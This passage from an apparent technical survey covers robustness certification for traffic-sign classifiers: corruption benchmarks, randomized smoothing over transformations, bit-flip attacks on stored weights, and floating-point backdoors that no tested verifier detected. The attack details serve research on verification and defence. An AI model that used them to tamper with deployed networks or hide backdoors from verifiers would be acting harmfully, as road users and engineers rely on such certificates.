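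*COMMIT* (2024) certifies the robustness of multi-sensor models to semantic perturbations, which a few parameters such as an angle can describe. It found that current multi-sensor models were more robust to these perturbations than single-sensor models, and that the result depended on how the model combined its sensors.

### Can one attacker deceive several sensors?

Treating attacks like independent faults can make a limit such as "at most two of five sensors" seem much safer than it is. Suppose each sensor gives a false reading on one trip in 1,000. If the errors are independent, at least three of the five fail together on only about one trip in 100 million. But if a single roadside device causes the errors in all five, they fail together on one trip in 1,000.

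The coordinated phantoms show how this assumption can fail. A check that only compares the camera with the lidar would find no conflict, because the attacker has made the two sensors agree. Khan and Hasan didn't build the attack, and they list several obstacles to doing so. Both false signals have to arrive within the same processing cycle, about 100 milliseconds for the lidar in their recordings. They also have to stay aligned while the car moves, and strong sunlight weakens an infrared projection.

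In physical experiments, *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) deceived a colour camera and an infrared depth sensor at once by using an inexpensive optical filter to show them different scenes. The targets were systems that detect photographs of existing pictures, and the experiments used portraits, an easier setting than moving cars. The result shows that one attack can fool sensors that use different kinds of light at the same time, but it doesn't establish that the attack on a car is practical.

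The distance between sensors or the difficulty of aligning the signals could still justify assuming a limit on how many sensors an attack affects. But few independent sources can provide a sign's label. Lidar and radar measure shape, distance and speed but usually cannot read the digits on a speed limit sign, and additional cameras photograph the same sticker. The sticker doesn't affect a stored map, although the map may be out of date.

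## Corrupted and transformed inputs

A photograph of a sign can be hard to read even if nobody has tampered with the sign or the image. Fog washes out the colours, a shaking camera mount blurs the digits, a dead pixel leaves a black dot and compression adds blocky artefacts. When such changes happen by chance, the manufacturer needs to know how often the classifier fails. An attacker who can choose the change, for example by spoofing a sensor, needs only one that causes a failure.

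### Random and worst-case corruption

Let T(x, z) be the image x after a corruption with parameters z, such as an angle or a fog density. A requirement for random corruption limits a probability over a distribution of z:

P(F(T(x, z)) ≠ F(x)) ≤ p.

A worst-case requirement covers a set Z and allows no exceptions:

for every z in Z: F(T(x, z)) = F(x).

A classifier can meet either requirement and fail the other. Suppose the tilt of a sign in photographs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Under the first requirement, the classifier may misread at most 1% of these photographs. Under the second, it must label the sign correctly at every tilt from −10 to 10 degrees.

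| Classifier | Tilts it misreads | Probability of a misreading | At most 1%? | Correct from −10 to 10 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 to 7.1 degrees | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| B | More than 10 degrees either way | 4.6% | No | Yes |

An attacker who knows classifier A's weakness can loosen a bolt and tilt the sign to 7.05 degrees. Classifier B resists every attacker who stays within 10 degrees but makes too many errors on ordinary roads.

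Random testing can support the first requirement. If 299 independent random tilts produce no error, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. But classifier A would pass the same test about 41% of the time, so passing is weak evidence about the worst case. The draws must also be independent, and hundreds of frames from one drive through fog may provide little more evidence than a single test.

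Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) compared random and deliberate changes to CIFAR-10 images in *TSS*, varying contrast and brightness by up to 40% each. An ordinary network's accuracy was 21.0% under random changes and 9.6% under changes found by an adaptive search.

A failure probability also depends on the assumed input distribution, and a car sold in a foggier country will encounter a different one. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, bounds the average loss over every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for large networks. The user must still estimate how far the new distribution is from the training distribution, and a bound on average loss doesn't guarantee that the model will classify any particular road sign correctly.

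Some corruptions take so few values that a computer can test them all and find the exact worst case. If an encoder has 100 quality settings, running the classifier 100 times tests them all for one photograph. A single black pixel in a 32 by 32 image can be in 1,024 places. Two black pixels give 523,776 combinations and three give about 178 million, so testing every combination soon becomes too slow.

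### Corruption benchmarks

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created ImageNet-C, the standard test for random corruption. It applies synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital effects to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 types of corruption, while *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 15, so published averages may cover different sets of corruptions.

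Many papers report errors relative to a reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) follows this practice and computes, for each corruption c,

CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates over all severities) / (sum of the reference model's error rates).

The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over all corruptions. If a model's error rates at the five severities are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the reference model's are twice as high, CE(c) is 50%. CE(c) also counts errors the model would make without corruption, which can hide differences in robustness. On one set of questions in *VLM-RobustBench*, the best vision-language model had a corruption error between 56% and 71%, depending on the kind of corruption. On a harder set, where the reference model performed poorly even without corruption, all models had corruption errors between 85% and 102%.

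Recent ImageNet-C results vary widely. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a seven-billion-parameter vision model trained without labels, reports an error score of 19.6 for that model, compared with 22.7 to 40.0 for the other models it scored. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP, an older model trained on captioned web images. CLIP's accuracy was 55.0% under brightness changes but 13.0% under Gaussian noise. An average that weights both equally doesn't predict performance on a road where one is common and the other is rare.

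High ImageNet-C scores have also become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a good score may reflect familiarity with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. They built a replacement benchmark with six artificial distortions, including mosaics, stickers and shifted image strips, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on it. The best models matched or beat the best human observers.

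Training one large model on the new distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. If a car maker needs a classifier that can handle fog, it doesn't matter whether the classifier learned to do so from foggy photographs. But the result is weak evidence of robustness to corruptions left out of training.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common kinds of image edit, such as compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust.

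Severe corruption can make an image's original label the wrong output. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. If fog makes a stop sign invisible, the classifier should abstain rather than answer "stop".

### Few parameters, large distances

Adding 0.1 to every colour value in a 32 by 32 photograph makes it slightly brighter. A single parameter describes this change, but the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, and the ℓ∞ distance is about 25/255, both well beyond the radii in the earlier certificates. Rotating a sign by a few degrees also produces a large distance, because many pixels along the edges of its black digits switch between black and white.

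A norm ball large enough to contain such changes would contain far too much else. For brightness shifts of up to 0.4, the ℓ∞ radius would have to be 0.4, not far below the 0.5 that is enough to turn any image grey. The better perturbation set contains only the transformed images:

S(x) = {T(x, α) : α in A},

where A is a range of parameters, such as angles from −30 to 30 degrees. With one parameter, S(x) is a curve through the space of images. Checking a grid of points on this curve doesn't prove anything about the gaps between them. A test at every whole degree, for example, would miss classifier A's errors between 7.0 and 7.1 degrees.

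### Smoothing over the parameters

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), the method of Li, Rimanic and colleagues, randomises the parameters of the transformation. To certify robustness to brightness changes, it makes copies of the image, changes the brightness of each by a random amount, classifies them and takes a vote.

The proof is simplest if applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with the sum of the two parameters:

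T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, α + β).

Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur also has this property if α is the squared width of the blur. An attacker's shift α then only moves the centre of the random parameters, so the smoothing theorem applies to the parameter instead of the pixels. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a lower bound p on the top label's vote share, the certified radius is again

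R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

but now in units of brightness. With σ = 0.4, a label needs 84.1% of the votes for a certified brightness shift of 0.4. The number of pixels doesn't enter the formula.

A finite sample still limits the certified radius. On ImageNet, TSS tried to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels from 100,000 samples. With σ = 20 pixels, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 76 pixels, so the measured certified accuracy was 0%. It rose to 50.0% with σ = 30 and 55.4% with σ = 40.

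Blur can only be positive, so TSS draws its parameter from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If the mean is m, the worst-case argument gives a radius of

R = m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, R is about 39. This covers squared widths up to 36, or blurs up to 6 pixels wide.

Image changes in real cameras don't always satisfy the composition rule. A pixel cannot be brighter than 1, so adding 0.2 to a pixel at 0.9 gives 1, and then subtracting 0.2 gives 0.8, not the original 0.9. TSS certifies brightness changes without this cut-off, so its certificate doesn't directly cover an overexposed photograph. For shifts, TSS fills the empty edge with a mirror image of the picture, which no camera does. Black edges would break the composition rule, but there are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so a program can test them one by one.

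### Transformations that need interpolation

Rotation and scaling break the composition rule for a different reason. Transformed pixels rarely line up with the pixel grid, so software computes each new value as a weighted average of nearby pixels. Each repetition blurs the image further.

Shifting the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right, by averaging each value with its left neighbour, gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), whereas shifting the original row by one full pixel gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two results are an ℓ2 distance of 0.61 apart, although both represent a total shift of one pixel.

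TSS therefore certifies rotation with ordinary pixel noise, in four steps:

1. Choose N angles spread evenly over the range and rotate the original image to each of them.
2. Apply Gaussian smoothing to each rotated image. All must receive the original label, and each gets a certified ℓ2 radius. Let R be the smallest.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N samples.
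4. If M is less than R, certify the whole range.

The proof is that, for any angle the attacker chooses, the resulting image lies within M of a sampled image, whose certificate covers everything within R.

The third step is difficult because there are infinitely many angles between two samples. TSS places a second, finer set of n points in each gap and computes the squared distance to the sampled images at each point. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Between two neighbouring fine points, the squared distance is at most the average of its values at those points plus L times their spacing. M² is the largest of these bounds over the whole range. Pixels far from the centre contribute more to L because they move along a longer arc.

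This two-level scheme, called stratified sampling, greatly reduces computation. One CIFAR-10 setting used N = 556 and n = 200. Over a range from −10 to 10 degrees, that would put a sampled angle every 0.036 degrees and a fine point every 0.00018 degrees. Only the 556 sampled angles need votes from the classifier, up to 10,000 each, or 5.6 million in total. Smoothing at every fine point would take about 1.1 billion. TSS also stops sampling an angle once its radius clearly exceeds M, and stops trying to certify the image if any angle fails.

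Before classification, the method blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle, so that corners entering or leaving the picture don't cause sudden jumps. This would remove little of a sign in the middle of the crop.

### What TSS certified

These are the ImageNet results for the smoothed classifiers and for an undefended network with a clean accuracy of 74.4%:

| Transformation | Certified accuracy of TSS | Accuracy of TSS under adaptive attack | Accuracy of undefended network under adaptive attack |
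|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, each ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The method works best where the composition rule holds. For rotation and scaling, it has to use pixel noise instead, which lowered clean accuracy to 46.2% and 50.8%, respectively. The undefended network withstood scaling attacks better than the smoothed one, but its robustness was not proven. The attack results are still some evidence of robustness, because a search over one parameter can be far more thorough than a search over 3,072 pixel values.

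On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 63.6% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, while the best earlier method in its comparison certified at most 49.37%. Certifying one ImageNet image took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

The table is about five years old and predates the gains from diffusion denoisers. Those gains should carry over, since the rotation certificate depends on ordinary Gaussian smoothing. The proof would remain valid if the four-step procedure used a classifier with such a denoiser, but the gain would depend on how well that classifier recognises rotated images.

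TSS also helped against some corruptions that its certificates don't cover. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, a TSS model trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts reached 67.4% empirical accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the undefended network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed to improve robustness to corruption. On ImageNet-C, it reached 21.9%, below AugMix's 25.7%. No certificate covers the snow or frost in these tests.

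### Certifying a photograph that may already be rotated

TSS starts from the original image, but a car receives only the photograph, which may already be rotated. This is a problem because, with interpolation, rotating the photograph back by the same angle doesn't restore the original. Norm balls don't have this problem, since x is within ε of x′ whenever x′ is within ε of x.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev distinguish two guarantees in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. A distributional guarantee uses an error bound estimated on training images and holds with a stated probability for a random new image. An individual guarantee applies to the specific image the classifier receives. To obtain it, they compute a range for every pixel of the unknown original image and bound the interpolation error over all originals within those ranges.

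In their worked example, the rotation lies between 23 and 26 degrees, and the received image implies that one pixel of the original was between 0.73 and 1. Repeating the calculation with the new ranges can narrow them further. With the distributional guarantee, they certified 73% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, Li, Rimanic and colleagues report that the method certifies 16%, and only against randomly chosen angles.

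### Perturbation sets from a generative model

No simple formula describes wet snow on a sign. A generative model G can instead learn such changes from examples. It takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and returns a corrupted image. The perturbation set becomes

S(x) = {G(x, z) : ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r},

where z₀ represents a typical corruption and r sets how far the others may differ from it.

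The distribution-shift benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe joins a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits and treats them as one network. The generator has learned to produce sheared digits, which lean to one side. The verifier has to prove that the classifier correctly labels every image generated from a ball of latent vectors. The combined network has 792 inputs, but the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 digit stay fixed, so presumably only eight inputs vary.

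In another benchmark, a generator replaces the camera that supplies images to a controller steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then work with ranges for these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator has not learned to produce signs with snow on their lower half, the proof does not cover them. A generator can also produce images that no camera would record, which makes the requirement needlessly hard to meet, or images in which the digits have changed, which makes the requirement wrong.

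Engineers can measure the first problem with pairs of clean and corrupted photographs that they kept out of training. For each pair, they search for a latent vector within the allowed ball that reproduces the corrupted photograph. If they find one for every pair in an independent sample of 299, they can be 95% confident that the generator covers at least 99% of such corruptions. The proof covers the worst case among the generated images, but its relevance to real driving conditions depends on this statistical estimate.

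The reproduction will rarely be exact. An additional ℓ2 ball around every generated image could cover small differences, much as TSS accounts for the distance between sampled angles. Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified formula-based transformations combined with an ℓ2 perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they allowed rotations up to 30 degrees and brightness changes up to 20%. Adding an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.05 lowered certified accuracy from 61.4% to 55.2%.

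### Camera motion

As a car approaches a sign, its camera photographs the sign from slightly different positions. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, tests robustness to camera movement indoors. Its networks classify 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 object classes. The benchmark renders the images from a point cloud, a dense three-dimensional map of the room, as the camera moves forwards and backwards or turns left and right.

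Ladner and colleagues give example ranges of only 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 0.00001 metres in less than a millionth of a second. Turning a camera by 0.00025 degrees moves its line of sight by about 0.09 millimetres at a distance of 20 metres.

The ranges have to be so small because the benchmark turns a camera movement with one parameter into a box with 5,376 dimensions for the verifier to check. It finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves, then lets every pixel vary independently between those two values.

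Suppose a straight vertical edge between black and white moves across four pixels in each of ten rows. Moving it one pixel at a time produces only five different pictures. But each of the 40 pixels is sometimes black and sometimes white, so the box, which bounds each pixel separately, also contains about a trillion black-and-white combinations (2^40) and all the greys in between. The classifier may handle all five pictures correctly and still fail on another image in the box. The ranges are therefore tiny because the box describes the movement loosely, and they don't imply that the networks fail after larger movements.

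Splitting the movement into short pieces keeps each box small. Covering one centimetre in both directions takes 1,000 pieces of the benchmark's size, which is feasible for one direction of movement but not for every combination of position and angle.

Smoothing over the camera's position avoids the boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, MetaRoom simplifies a one-parameter problem that Hanjiang Hu and others had studied in earlier work, which includes methods for smoothing over camera motion. The computer renders each picture from a three-dimensional map, not from the previous picture, so moving the camera 3 centimetres and then 2 gives the same picture as moving it 5. The composition rule therefore holds, and the certified radius is in metres. For example, if a label received at least 99% of the votes with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the radius would be about 11.6 centimetres,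 more than 10,000 times the benchmark's example.

The method needs an image from each randomly chosen position, but a car normally has no detailed map of the scene from which to render these images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) instead uses generated views of radar images. With the same number of classifier runs, this gave substantially higher accuracy under attack than ordinary randomized smoothing. Certifying a vote over the generated views against real camera movements would also require a bound on the difference between the generated views and the true ones.

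## Manipulating the model and its hardware after deployment

An input certificate applies to one fixed function. Its proof allows the image to vary but assumes that the network's weights and the arithmetic that turns them into scores stay the same. If either changes after the car leaves the factory, the proof is still correct for the old function but does not cover the one the car now runs.

A classifier's behavior can change after deployment because an attacker alters the weights in memory, because the software and hardware compute the scores differently than the verifier assumed, or because the manufacturer installs a legitimate update.

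Flipping a single bit in a stored weight can make a classifier much easier to fool. Suppose the car's computer stores the three-pixel classifier as 8-bit whole numbers in units of 1/60. The weights (2, −1, 2) become 120, −60 and 120, and the constant b = −1 becomes −60. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it in the first weight turns 120 into −8, which represents about −0.13. The stop sign x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) then scores 0.047 instead of 0.9. The label is still "stop", so a test on the clean image doesn't detect the change, but the certified ℓ2 radius has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.02. Darkening the third pixel by 0.05 now changes the label to "speed limit".

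### Bit flips in stored weights

Ageing, radiation and low supply voltage can flip bits in memory, and attackers can flip them on purpose. In the best-known method, Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program.

In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) looked for bit flips that weaken a network's robustness while leaving its ordinary accuracy almost intact. They simulated the attack on four small networks with 8-bit weights, all trained to resist adversarial images. The first two networks in the table classify handwritten digits, and the other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

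| Network | Flipped bits | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robustness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3 | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.591, 0.237 |
| FCN-2 | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.716, 0.194 |
| LeNet-5 | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.504, 0.201 |
| AlexNet | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.683, 0.196 |

The robustness score fell by 59.9% to 72.9%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The same networks without robust training scored between 0.081 and 0.163, so the bit flips removed more than 80% of the gain from that training. The score measures the gap between the two most probable classes relative to the size of the image, so it isn't a certified radius. The simulated attacker also knew all the weights and could flip exactly the chosen bits. Even so, the simulation shows that a car could pass a routine accuracy test after losing most of its robustness.

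Newer attacks require less knowledge of the model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on ten networks, including four language models, carried out without seeing their weights or using any test data. When every chosen bit flipped as intended, each network fell to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. On a real computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer, the median attack still reduced all four language models to chance. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

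Researchers had regarded quantisation, which stores weights as small whole numbers, as a partial defence against bit flips. One flip can change a 32-bit floating-point weight from 0.078125 to about 2.7 × 10^37, whereas an 8-bit weight can move only within a narrow range. Quantisation does protect against random flips. Up to 64 flips spread over all parameters left the median accuracy of five of the six image classifiers almost unchanged. But quantised networks keep a few parameters at higher precision, and flips in those do far more damage. Further training didn't reliably repair the damage either, as four of the six image classifiers fell to chance accuracy in every run when the owner kept training while the attack continued.

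The car can easily detect a collapse to chance accuracy by running the classifier on a few stored photographs with known labels. A classifier altered by the 2021 attack would probably pass that test. Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the computer that holds the weights, so the threat model for the sign classifier should state whether outside software can run there.

### Proving resistance to bit flips

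The robustness property can cover altered weights and altered images together:

for every θ′ in T(θ) and every x′ in S(x): F(x′; θ′) = F(x; θ).

The difficulty is the size of T(θ), the set of weights the attacker can produce. A model with one million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single-bit flips, about 32 trillion pairs of flips and about 85 quintillion combinations of three.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which tries to prove this property or find a flip that violates it. In its threat model, the attacker can alter any one parameter by flipping up to a fixed number of its bits. BFAVerifier replaces that parameter with an interval containing all the values that flips could give it, which avoids a separate proof for each flip. It then bounds the scores much as a verifier does for an input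 certificate.

For the three-pixel classifier, four intervals cover all 32 single flips. Every pixel of x is positive, so the score is lowest when the altered parameter is lowest.

| Parameter | Stored value | Range after one flip | Lowest score for x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 120 | −8 to 124 | 0.05 | Safe |
| Second weight | −60 | −124 to 68 | 0.37 | Safe |
| Third weight | 120 | −8 to 124 | −0.81 | Vulnerable |
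| Constant b | −60 | −124 to 68 | −0.17 | Vulnerable |

These results are for the unaltered image. If the attacker may also darken a pixel by 0.05, the first weight becomes vulnerable too.

An interval also contains values that no flip can produce. For example, no single flip can turn 120 into 0, although 0 lies between −8 and 124. In a larger network, a failed bound may therefore be a false alarm. BFAVerifier reduces false alarms in two ways. It treats negative and positive values separately, because bounds are much looser when a weight's sign is unknown, and it halves any interval that still fails. It passes the remaining parameters to an exact solver. For ReLU networks, the combined method is sound and complete given enough time. Using intervals instead of checking each flip separately cut the computing time for 8-bit networks from about 488 to 15 hours on a graphics card, while still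 proving almost the same parameters safe.

In the experiments, each task combined a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the number of flips. The tool had one hour for most tasks.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Disproved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digit classifiers with 8,280 to 52,460 parameters, one flip, unaltered images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit classifier with 109,700 parameters, up to four flips | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
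| Digit classifier with 129,900 parameters, up to four flips | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks, up to four flips | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks did worst, even though Zhang and colleagues had selected only properties that they could prove for the intact networks. Changing a single parameter was enough to violate the property in 133 of the 165 tasks. In each of the six small digit classifiers, the interval analysis proved at least 99.2% of the parameters safe, but one vulnerable parameter is enough to disprove the property. A manufacturer can use the list of vulnerable parameters to protect only those.

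The largest networks in the study had about six million parameters, but BFAVerifier checked only a random sample of them and so proved nothing about any of these networks as a whole. Its threat model also excludes the attacks described above. It allows changes to only one weight, while the 2021 attack changes dozens. It assumes that every parameter has the same low precision, whereas Abumandour and colleagues target parameters stored at high precision.

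### Theoretical and practical soundness

A certificate can fail even if every weight is intact. Most verifiers bound the scores that exact arithmetic would give, but a deployed system, such as a car's computer, rounds after almost every operation. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact score, and practically sound if they contain every score the deployed system could produce. They note that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "implementation gap".

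Rounding makes the result of a floating-point calculation depend on the precision and the order of the operations. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24 and evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 0. Double precision gives 1, and so does single precision if the computer subtracts first, as in 2^24 − 2^24 + 1.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and still miss a result that the deployed network can produce. Suppose a neuron uses 32-bit floating point to add up 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it. From left to right, the answer is 512. If the computer starts with 2^24, it loses each 1 to rounding, and the answer is 0. An interval computed for the first order contains 512 but not 0. The order in a deployed system depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and parallel processing can make it vary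 from run to run.

An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this. Szász and colleagues added a few neurons to a digit classifier that compute a sum of this kind. One result leaves the classifier working normally, and another makes it output wrong labels. The trigger is a property of the computer, so no test image can reveal the backdoor in an environment that doesn't activate it. Two versions react to precision, one to single and one to double, and each was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Three more versions react to the order of addition, and the researchers ran these in eight environments with different libraries, processors and batch sizes.

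They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks. One verifier was β-CROWN, which is part of the tool that won the 2026 contest.

| What activates the backdoor | Environments that activated it | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 for each version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
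| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The precision backdoor is the clearest failure, because it worked in practice and every verifier missed it. The hardest order backdoor never activated in the tests, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because a manufacturer can rarely list every order that a complex system might use. In the easy version of the order backdoor, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same graphics card switched the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

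If the deployed system always uses the same known order and precision, interval bounds computed with that order and precision are practically sound. Otherwise, a verifier must find an order that gives the lowest possible score, or compute a lower bound on that score. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they don't offer a practically sound verifier.

### When rounding produces a false certificate

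An attacker can also exploit rounding errors without changing the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed test images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust. They then searched the norm ball around each dimmed image for an image that the deployed software misclassified. Across 64 images and five software implementations, they succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A faster but less accurate way of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

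Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is not a reliable fix for rounding error, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough and an attacker who designs the network can enlarge the error. A looser verifier gave no false results on their dimmed images, but only because it couldn't prove any of them robust. It still produced false robustness certificates for a network built to defeat it.

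*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether Lipschitz certificates are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates existed at radii of up to about 2 × 10^−6. A search among certified test images found no false certificates at the radii used in practice.

The result changed when the attacker controlled the weights. Murray modified the networks so that large numbers cancel inside them, which magnifies rounding errors about a million times but barely changes the function they would compute in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 were false, as were at least 370 (7.9%) of a CIFAR-10 classifier's certificates. Rounding therefore seems to be a small risk if the car maker trained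 the network, but a serious one if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

Murray's remedy adds a term to the Lipschitz check. If L is the margin's Lipschitz constant and D limits how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the ball, the prediction is certified when

margin > L·ε + D.

The three-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.9 and an L of 3. At a radius of 0.25, L·ε is 0.75, so the check succeeds if D is below 0.15. In the experiments, the new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The tool handles fully connected networks and assumes standard rounding rules. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the program that applies it.

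### Counterexamples at the boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a contest between verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarges the perturbation set, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. For example, the three-pixel classifier is robust at a radius of 0.29999, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit a counterexample at 0.30005.

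In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the original limits exactly. They checked the output by running the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and counted against any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output met them only within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample didn't count against other tools.

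The rule makes the scores reproducible. It can't determine which answer is right in exact arithmetic, because the reference software rounds too. A counterexample very close to the boundary might also fail on another computer. A car manufacturer should therefore replay counterexamples on the car's own computer, which is the relevant reference.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem because adding integers in any order gives the same result, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every value as a whole number of small steps, so it shares this advantage, and its rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention it as a route to practically sound verification. Jia and Rinard similarly propose making the steps larger than any possible implementation error, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error.

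A network with 8-bit weights doesn't necessarily use exact integer arithmetic. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues verified, only the stored parameters are integers, and the computer converts them back to floating point before using them. The verifier must also model the integer network itself, including where it rounds. Exact arithmetic doesn't make a classifier robust, as the counterexamples for the binarised traffic-sign networks in the 2026 contest showed.

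### Detecting and repairing altered weights

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show whether the stored weights have changed. If the manufacturer signs the hash, the car can also check where the file came from. But a check at start-up doesn't protect the copy in working memory. The car can repeat the check while driving, though flips may go unnoticed between checks. At 30 images per second and one check every ten seconds, the altered network could classify up to 300 images before the next check.

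Error-correcting codes can repair a limited number of flipped bits by storing check bits from which the computer can reconstruct the original values. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides these check bits in the least important bits of layers that tolerate small changes, so the code needs no extra memory. In one test, the code restored an image classifier's accuracy to 94.9% after 500 chosen flips had reduced it to 10.1%. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong.

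Near-normal accuracy doesn't restore a certificate, because the code repairs only the high-order bits. Small errors can remain, so the repaired network may differ from the certified one. Hiding the check bits also alters some weights slightly, so the manufacturer has to certify the network after this step. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that the less sensitive layers can hold enough check bits to cover at most about 48% of a model. They also assume, in their main fault model, that the layers holding the check bits stay intact.

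Abumandour and colleagues point out that most other defences protect the quantised weights but not the high-precision parameters, and that earlier work produced Rowhammer flips even in memory with error correction. They also tested a defence in which a smaller network checks the main one. After an attack on both networks, the defence flagged more than 96% of inputs but couldn't recover the right labels. A car with this defence would detect the problem but need a fallback for almost every sign.

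Checking the weights doesn't establish that the computation was right. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that checks a network's results up to a permitted rounding error for each operation. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation. It requires neither trusted hardware nor identical results on every machine. Resolving a dispute takes time, so the method suits a remote computing service better than a car that has to brake. The permitted error must also be smaller than the gap between the top two labels' scores, or a result with the wrong label could pass the check.

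### Updates and recertification

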